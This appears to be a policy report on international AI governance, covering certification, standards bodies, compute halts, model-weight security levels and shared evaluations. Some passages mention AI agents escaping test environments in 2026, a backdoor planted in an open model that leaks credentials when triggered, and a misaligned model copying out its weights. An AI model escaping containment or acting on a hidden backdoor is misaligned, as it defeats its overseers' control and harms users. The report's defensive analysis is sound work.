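Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed checking the governments that regulate AI companies instead of sending inspectors into the companies. States would found an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for advanced AI. The organisation would certify each country whose rules and oversight met the standards. Members could then ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods had AI anywhere in their supply chain, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate.

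One model for a binding agreement is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago, sets standards for aircraft, crews and airports, and its auditors examine whether governments enforce them. It cannot ground an airline, so the pressure to comply comes from national regulators. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration stops foreign airlines from adding US routes if their home country's oversight falls short, which gives those airlines a good reason to lobby their own government for better inspectors. Regroup Playbook prefers this model to the nuclear one because governments tightly restricted nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is already part of daily life.

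In this design, the organisation's main power is to grant, refuse or withdraw a certificate. The standards bind states, and affect companies through national licences and lost customers abroad. A developer in a well-regulated country would have no direct contact with international officials.

The import ban would be very hard to apply as written. A customs officer can check where an aircraft is registered, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Since so many products now involve some AI, a literal ban would come close to ending trade with the country. Members could start with AI services and chips, which are much easier to trace, and leave ordinary goods alone. They would lose some leverage, but if governments enforced the narrower ban, it would put more pressure on a country than a broad ban they ignored.

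A certificate also covers every company in a country, including the most reckless. In aviation, crashes help reveal which governments have weak oversight, and the industry has had decades to learn from them. The break-ins of 2026 have given AI regulators some comparable evidence, but nobody knows whether regulators will have many more small accidents to learn from before a large one.

### A standards board created by a summit

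An organisation like the aviation agency needs a founding treaty, and the one signed in Chicago took more than two years to enter into force. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay of December 2026, Trager keeps the idea of certifying countries but proposes that leaders or ministers create a standards body through a joint statement. He thinks the body could be running within months.

His main example is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Members must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines in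 the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars, so many banks stop doing business in those countries. The Task Force has grown from 16 to 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It can also move quickly, and adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Trager's AI body would work in a similar way. Its standards could:

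- prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure;
- require countries to make their developers accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties;
- allow AI to develop the next generation of AI with minimal human involvement only under strict oversight, and only if people can stop the process.

Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The body would only need to read a country's laws to see whether it had adopted the standards. It could monitor actual practice through data from the companies that supply computing power and information-sharing agreements with the leading developers.

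A state that joined this arrangement would take on no duty under international law, so it is not strictly a treaty. The rules would become binding only when each member wrote them into national law. That is a weakness on paper, but the Task Force has changed more national laws than many treaties have.

More seriously, the same pressure might not work on the countries that matter most for AI. The financial blacklist has been used against countries such as Iran and North Korea, which the rest of the world can cut off at a bearable cost. The United States has three quarters of the world's AI computing power, so countries that cut it off would suffer more than it would.

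Trager replies that other countries control things the leaders need. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, Germany its precision optics, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their chipmaking materials. He expects Beijing and Washington to join, especially if their trading partners do. But most of these suppliers rely on the United States for their defence and would be reluctant to use this leverage against Washington. They would find it easier to use against China, and Beijing might then see the board as another version of the American-led technology group behind the San Francisco Declaration.

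The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support a version of this design. In June 2026, they called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). American leadership would make it easier for the United States to join and harder for China.

Britain may try a broader version through the G20, whose presidency it is taking over from the United States. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a global agreement on AI that leaders will "ratify" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. G20 leaders issue declarations, which states do not ratify, so a board of Trager's kind is more likely than a treaty. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, says Burnham hopes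 to copy Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Few people know what form Burnham's pact would take, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

### A halt above a compute threshold

The designs so far let developers continue as long as they follow the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop them. Its aim is to prevent anyone from building an AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely, which the authors say could take decades. The draft sets these limits, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

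- No one may carry out a new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP are free of both.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, has to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 20 times as much compute as the ban allows. People could go on using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at anything near the current scale.

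The limit on chips makes the ban much harder to evade than the lower threshold. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². A small group could therefore do a medium-sized run without approval and without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection, but it could hardly train a forbidden model.

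Because better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits, the agreement would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or could undermine verification. It would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This is the most intrusive part of the plan because inspectors would have to judge what scientists are thinking about, rather than just count chips.

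The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add other members later, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. The proposal keeps the number of governments that must agree to a change small so that the coalition can react quickly, but it also calls for nearly every country to join. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last a couple of years before the next competitor did. The rest of the world would then be bound by rules that two governments had made. Balakrishnan said that any lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, and it is difficult to see how this one would.

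The authors acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets during verification, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

That last point is the main objection, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs applies it even to a narrow slowdown that starts only when models reach agreed risk thresholds. It argues that governments now associate AI with survival, influence and military advantage, so a slowdown depends on trust that rivals lack. Balakrishnan said he thought it was too late to call for a halt because of the same rivalry and the money at stake for the leading companies.

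A group of researchers has replied with a plan that would need less trust. Members of the group describe this "hardwired pause" in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Countries would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became plentiful. Training a model well beyond today's frontier takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, so anyone who cheated would have to hide an enormous operation for that long. According to the article, the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

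This makes the promise easier to check and would let companies keep earning money from their existing models. But it doesn't explain why either government would make the promise. Both would have to agree while the training-capable chips were still in use, and the country behind at that point would be agreeing to stay behind.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold triggers an audit instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI security institutes would oversee the audits, and development would continue unless the network found the risks unacceptable and paused it. Governments might find this easier to sign, but the institutes would face the difficult decision of whether to stop a rival's or an ally's most valuable project based on tests that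 cannot prove a model dangerous or safe.

The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. Their model is closest to the conditional treaty, because it centres on the two leading powers and relies on limits that an auditor can check. If they are right about the incentives, each government would accept limits once it could see the other keeping them, and good verification would answer much of the Australian Institute's objection. Verification would answer only part of that objection if each government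 would still prefer to race while the other held back.

### One project with shared ownership

Governments could also end the race to develop advanced AI by allowing only one institution in the world to do it. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such an institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its member states would pay for it, share the benefits and prohibit all other advanced AI development on their territory. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The proposal includes no argument that governments would agree to this.

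A monopoly has a large practical advantage in monitoring. If the only lawful frontier project is the shared one, monitors only have to detect private training runs, not judge whether they are safe. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) conclude that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than other arrangements but might erode national sovereignty. In 1946, the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology, with an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

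Belfield proposes a smaller version in which the United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies. They would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. Training would take place at facilities with extensive security controls. Belfield argues that the project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single state. Access to advanced chips would be a key reason to take part. Until the last phase, however, the partnership would be in a race with China.

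Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites, shows how ownership of a joint AI project might work. Members voted in proportion to their shares, and Comsat, an American company, started with about 61%. The United States accepted an international organisation largely because it controlled this one. The American share fell as more countries joined, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A similar arrangement for AI could attract the United States because it would begin with most of the votes, while its partners would get access to models they could not build alone.

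But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist without much harm, whereas a second AI project would restart the race that the first was meant to end. If China refused to join as a junior partner, the founders would have to offer it nearly equal control, which would make the arrangement much less appealing to the US government.

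Critics also worry about giving one institution control over such a powerful technology. Supporters can reply that a few companies already have this control, and that owners from many countries would watch each other. This reply is plausible for ordinary abuses but less convincing if the owners fall out, because whichever government hosts the data centres could take them over.

### How much depends on Washington and Beijing

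The US and Chinese governments are far from adopting any of these designs. In September 2026 they agreed on AI talks and an incident channel. These are what War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) calls confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and have no verification or enforcement.

Other countries could start some of these designs without the United States and China. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, the EU and others could open their combined markets only to developers that accept testing before deployment and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want these countries to agree on a common agenda before the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027. The market conditions would reach American and Chinese companies that want customers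 in those countries, but not models that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

Governments can combine these designs. The Carnegie Endowment expected overlapping institutions because AI raises too many different problems for any single body to handle. A board created at a summit could write the first standards while governments negotiate a UN convention, and a later protocol could make those standards binding.

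| Design | Speed | Membership | How binding | Dependence on US and Chinese consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with protocols | Years, and longer for each protocol | Any state | Binding, but detailed duties apply only to states that join a protocol | Can start without either; its protocols would miss most frontier developers |
| Inspecting agency | Years or decades, in Belfield's estimate | American allies first, then other states | Binding, with inspections | High, because both must admit inspectors |
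| Certification of countries | Probably years, if it needs a founding treaty | Any state that meets the standards | Binding on members, with trade restrictions on outsiders | Can start without either; hard to enforce against the US |
| Standards board created by a summit | Months, in Trager's estimate | A founding group that grows | Political at first, then binding through national law | Can start without either; needs them to join later |
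| Halt above a compute threshold | Quick only if both powers want it | US and China at the centre, then nearly every state | Binding, with bans on training and some research | Total |
| Conditional treaty | Similar to the halt, with less to give up | States with frontier developers, then others | Binding, with power to pause development | High |
| Joint project | Years, beginning with a pilot | US and allies, or all states for a monopoly | Binding, and members give up separate frontier projects | Needs the US to start and China to end the race |

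## Standards for protecting models and data centres

Whichever design governments choose, they will need a written standard for how well developers must protect their models. The San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to work against the theft of AI technology but does not specify a level of protection. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the declaration, mentions only a proposed working group on security and resilience.

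### What a standard has to cover

A model's weights are the most important part to protect. RAND, an American research institute, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a frontier model, including computing power and training data. To run a stolen copy, a thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, so a developer can slow theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to transfer.

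That approach does not work for training code and research methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a valuable technique can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know a complete method. They think a developer might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and remote work to protect against the most capable states.

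The standard should cover data centres, staff and suppliers because a thief can reach a model's weights through any of them. RAND counted 38 methods of attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribing an employee or getting an accomplice hired. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Spending on defences against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere, so a standard that covered only computer networks would leave buildings and staff exposed.

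Since the escapes of 2026, a standard also has to keep AI agents under test from getting out. The US body that tests advanced models, part of the standards agency NIST, published guidance on this in October with two security agencies. According to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), developers should:

- give an agent access only to what its task requires;
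- limit its network connections to an approved list, through a gateway that people monitor;
- find and restrict any channel through which it could copy model weights;
- be able to stop it quickly;
- assume that it will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should also assess the risks before a training run or test starts. The practices are voluntary, but Johnson, in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), calls them the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing test environments.

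### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how much protection is enough uses a scale from the 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. The scale defines each level by the attacker a system should be able to stop, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
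| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disloyal employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on data leaving the weight store, specialised hardware for outside connections, four layers |
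| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight layers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in the attacker's effort. A leading state can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year but reserves SL5 operations for a handful of targets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

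RAND's security level (SL) scale is more reliable at its lower levels than at its higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A treaty that required SL4 would therefore rest on a judgement that specialists dispute. RAND also says that its lists of security measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

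### Where developers stand

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report.

Anthropic's risk report from August is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic also said no other leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said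 the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

SL3 looks achievable soon. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it down into 262 controls that a developer could put in place within 6 to 12 months. An agreement could make SL3 its minimum without waiting for new technology.

SL5 is much further away, and RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The non-profit SL5 Task Force, which published Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Under the draft, a developer would do its frontier work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in even more isolated "enclaves", each of which would be inside a single building and run only code the developer has tested and approved. A physical limit on outgoing data would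 protect the weights even if every other defence failed.

The draft would require developers to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. It also has no measures designed specifically to stop a misaligned model from copying itself out, although many defences against spies would help with that. For now, the American guidance on containing agents is more useful for this problem.

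Companies have also made their own commitments. Anthropic reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company has committed to keep at least these protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic also makes broader recommendations to the industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

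### Why the weakest site matters

Anthropic's reluctance is understandable. A developer that isolates its network will probably work more slowly, and the public gains little if someone then steals an equally dangerous model from a rival.

If n sites hold equivalent weights and each has an independent chance p of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten sites and a 5% chance at each, this is about 40%. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a reliable estimate of p. The odds RAND published with its 2024 study can't be used as one, because they cover single steps in an attack on an average technology company. For example, RAND gave amateurs less than a 20% chance of finding and using a flaw in a model's software, and the most capable states more than an 80% chance.

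If nine of the ten sites cut their risk of theft to 1% but the tenth is careless and has a 30% risk, the chance of at least one theft is still about 36%. Cutting the careless site's risk to 5% would reduce the total to about 13%, whereas further spending by the other nine could never get it below 30%. This is the best argument for a shared standard, and it applies within companies as well as between countries. RAND warns that one less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive protection. A customer that runs a developer's model on its own servers adds another site from which the model could be stolen.

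Real thefts would not be independent, because many data centres use the same software, and an unknown flaw in it might let an attacker into all of them. If each site kept its 5% risk but all ten failed together or not at all, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 40% to 5%. But the thief would get everything at once, and the 5% would probably rise, because attackers would have reason to put much more effort into finding a flaw that opens ten sites. A government that wants the weights can also look for the easiest target instead of attacking at random.

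A shared standard could worsen this problem if it made every developer buy the same products. Thiergart and colleagues address the problem for links between sites by requiring two encryption devices in series from different suppliers. A treaty could likewise require a common level of protection while letting developers reach it with different equipment.

### Measures or results

An agreement can prescribe measures, such as RAND's 262 controls, or require a result, such as the ability to stop an attack by a crime syndicate. The AI Act mostly does the latter by requiring "adequate" cybersecurity, and people can disagree about what is adequate.

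A standard that specifies results leaves engineers free to respond to new attacks. But RAND found that organisations left to set their own requirements can reach very different ideas of what good security is. Failure is also hard to detect. Many intrusions by states go unnoticed for years, so the absence of known breaches is very little evidence that a developer is secure. A government can much more easily check compliance with a standard that lists specific measures, such as installing a particular device. But the developer may work through the list and neglect a weakness that isn't on it, or the list may go out of date.

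The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. Both the United States and China are parties. The original treaty deals mainly with material in international transport. Its annexes sort the material into three categories by type and quantity, and prescribe protection for each. If a shipment in the highest category, such as two kilograms of plutonium, is stored along the way, the site must have a physical barrier with few entrances and guards in close contact with response forces. Only people whose trustworthiness the authorities have established may enter. Parties may not export material without assurances that it will have the prescribed protection in transit.

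A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended the convention to nuclear facilities and to material that stays within a country. For these, it mainly specifies what governments must achieve. Each government must maintain a system that protects against theft and sabotage, based on its own current assessment of the threat. It must also apply a set of general principles, such as using several layers of defence, as far as is reasonable and practicable.

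Governments accepted precise rules for shipments between countries and kept more freedom at home. An AI agreement could copy this by prescribing security measures for model weights that a developer sends to a data centre abroad. It would also need to cover developers' domestic sites, because theft from them is just as dangerous to other countries. For these sites, the agreement could specify the kind of attacker that each class of model must withstand and list minimum measures in an annex that is easier to update than the treaty.

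The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is an imperfect precedent for AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium to help determine its category, but they would have to test a model to determine which category it belongs in. The convention also excludes military material, and an AI treaty with the same exception would not protect a model held by an army. It requires governments to cooperate in recovering stolen material, which would not work for model weights because a thief could keep copies. An AI agreement would therefore have to put much more effort into preventing theft.

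### The burden on smaller companies

Strict standards could favour large companies, because a shielded building or a staff-vetting programme takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for AI rules that avoid concentrating power in a few companies or putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage.

Belfield answers that frontier training runs will soon cost billions of dollars, so only very large companies will be able to afford them, and compliance will cost little in comparison. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models, partly because rules based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly. This would spare start-ups, but company size is a poor test for security rules. A dangerous model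 is as useful to a thief when stolen from a small company as from a large one, so exempting small companies that hold such models would create the weak sites that a shared standard is meant to remove.

It would be better to attach the duty to the model and make compliance cheaper. Small companies could rent space in data centres that already comply, much as they get basic protection from cloud providers today. Governments could also pay for some of the research, perhaps as part of a national effort to reach SL5, as outlined in a proposal published by the Institute for Progress. A common rule would also reduce the disadvantage to cautious developers.

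### Weights that anyone can download

Security standards cannot protect weights that a developer has already published. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of such a model. Anyone can download it and remove its safety training, and Microsoft and Nvidia warn that the original provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

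In the calculation above, a published model is a site where p is 100%. If one developer publishes weights equivalent to those that nine others are guarding, the nine developers' precautions no longer keep the model's capabilities from anyone. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish weights, so an agreement without China would be weak in this respect even if every American laboratory reached SL5.

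A standard can still cover models that nobody has published yet. RAND says that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. An agreement would have to make this a rule. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the expense of guarding its weights by publishing them. Most models could still be published under this rule, so researchers and small companies could go on using them. Securing the few that could not would give governments time to strengthen their defences before someone published an equally capable model.

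Published models need protection against tampering. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's models. When the altered model ran in a coding tool and its trigger appeared, it leaked the project's login credentials. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users confirm that a file matches the one the developer released. A treaty could require developers to sign the models they publish. Signatures would protect honest users but would not stop anyone from misusing a genuine copy.

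## Shared evaluations and capability thresholds

If the rules for guarding or publishing a model depend on how dangerous it is, governments need a way to measure the danger that they all accept. Otherwise a model could pass in one country and fail in another, and no government would know how far to believe the others' results. A shared evaluation would have five steps:

1. A model crosses a trigger, such as an amount of training compute, and someone has to test it.
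2. Evaluators get access to the model.
3. They run tests that the parties agreed on in advance.
4. They compare the results with a threshold.
5. If the results exceed the threshold, a duty follows, such as adding safeguards, notifying other governments or delaying release.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. An AI security institute gives it hacking tasks from an agreed collection, and the model completes 60% of them. If the threshold is 50%, the developer has to improve its security before releasing the model.

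### What should trigger a test

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before the run starts, so a compute threshold gives evaluators time to prepare. Outsiders can also compare the developer's figure with the size of its data centre. A capability threshold is harder to use as a trigger because nobody knows whether a model has crossed it until someone tests the model.

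A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every h years. An ability that takes C operations today will take C / 2^(t/h) operations after t years. If h is one year, a figure chosen only for illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁴ in about three years and four months. A threshold still set at 10²⁵ would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

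*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about both kinds of threshold. The researchers came from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the OECD. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

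| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute should identify models that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
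| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Of all the statements in the survey, experts disagreed most about whether to have compute thresholds. Participants from companies tended to oppose using compute even to pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else tended to support it (0.79). In a public consultation that the researchers ran alongside the survey, 14 of the 45 respondents raised the problem of compute thresholds going out of date. One warned that a threshold set too high would become "a decorative measure".

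The experts agreed that when a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer should add safeguards (1.23) and, if it can't add adequate ones, pause development and deployment (0.83). For models that cross a compute threshold, they favoured further risk assessments (0.97) and, less strongly, notifying the government (0.65).

These results are only a rough guide to what governments might accept. About 61% of participants lived in the United States, Britain or France, and the survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Some of the answers also look dated. Participants strongly supported testing before deployment (1.46) and were less keen on testing during training (0.83), but the agents that escaped in 2026 did so before any release.

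The survey still suggests that it is sensible to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what the developer must do. Since an efficient model could stay below the compute threshold, an agreement could add a second trigger for smaller models that do unexpectedly well on a short screening test. Expensive testing by specialists could then be reserved for models that meet either condition.

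### What the institutes learned by testing together

Governments already have a network that could develop common tests. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so it has not endorsed the network's methods.

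The network's first joint test, in October and November 2024, used Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores:

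| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes found the cause of the gap between their GSM8K results by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. They had used different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different ways of extracting its final answer. Once they corrected for these differences, the results nearly matched.

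The gap on SQuAD2.0 arose because the American team chose to let the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions. If this had been a test of dangerous ability with a threshold of 80, the American team would have found that the model crossed it, but the British and Singaporean teams would not. Debugging could not have settled which government was right, because none of the teams had made a mistake.

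In February 2025, a second exercise examined whether results change with the language of the test. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are closer to the systems that worry governments. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two language models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. One model disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the models were more lenient.

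The other part of the July exercise gave two models a set of hacking challenges. Between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed involved faults in the virtual machines they were using. UK AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute) notes that the tasks were still solvable, but that the faults may have lowered the scores. Broken test environments hide a model's ability, and lenient graders overlook its bad behaviour. Both errors matter for an agreement because they make the model look safer than it is.

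The network turned these lessons into its first best-practice guide in July 2026. The guide tells evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, keep full logs, and record the model version and all settings. When evaluators adjust their instructions to get the best from a model, they should use different questions from those that produce the final score, to avoid tuning the instructions to the test itself. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test.

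The guide leaves out much of what a frontier agreement would need. It covers only tests that software can grade automatically, and excludes tests of agents, attempts to break through safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and how to interpret results. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

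The network will also find it harder to keep sharing code and logs when tests cover dangerous subjects. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends being as open as possible about methods while withholding details such as datasets on chemical, biological and cyber threats. The signatories of the November 2026 Paris declaration on AI safety and security likewise agreed to publish only their non-sensitive findings. Governments could still compare sensitive tests privately, but an institute would have to trust its foreign counterparts with material that might help someone build a weapon.

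### One model with two scores

The developer's own technology can affect a score even more than the institutes' choices did. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games whose rules a model must work out without instructions. The model plays through a harness, software that connects it to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

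Astra's best score was 62.7% with the harness that ARC Prize calls Standard and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With Standard, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The two scores also came from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, which produced the 62.7% score with Standard, Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% with the adapter.

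OpenAI had already objected to the standard approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings customers get. ARC Prize considers the shared harness the fair way to compare models from different companies, and now publishes both scores.

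The right test conditions depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Buyers comparing two models need both tested under the same conditions, while a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know the most a model can do, because an attacker will use whatever harness works best.

A company wants a high score when it is advertising a model, but not when a high score would trigger an expensive duty. If an agreement had imposed a duty on any model scoring above 80% and let developers choose the harness, OpenAI could have avoided the duty by choosing the Standard harness for Astra, without changing the model. Comparing scores obtained under different conditions can also mislead people who have no reason to cheat. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol,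 although the two scores came from different harnesses.

An agreement therefore has to fix at least these conditions along with the pass mark:

- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards are on;
- the harness and tools it can use;
- how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets;
- how evaluators grade its answers;
- what happens when the score is too close to the threshold to be sure.

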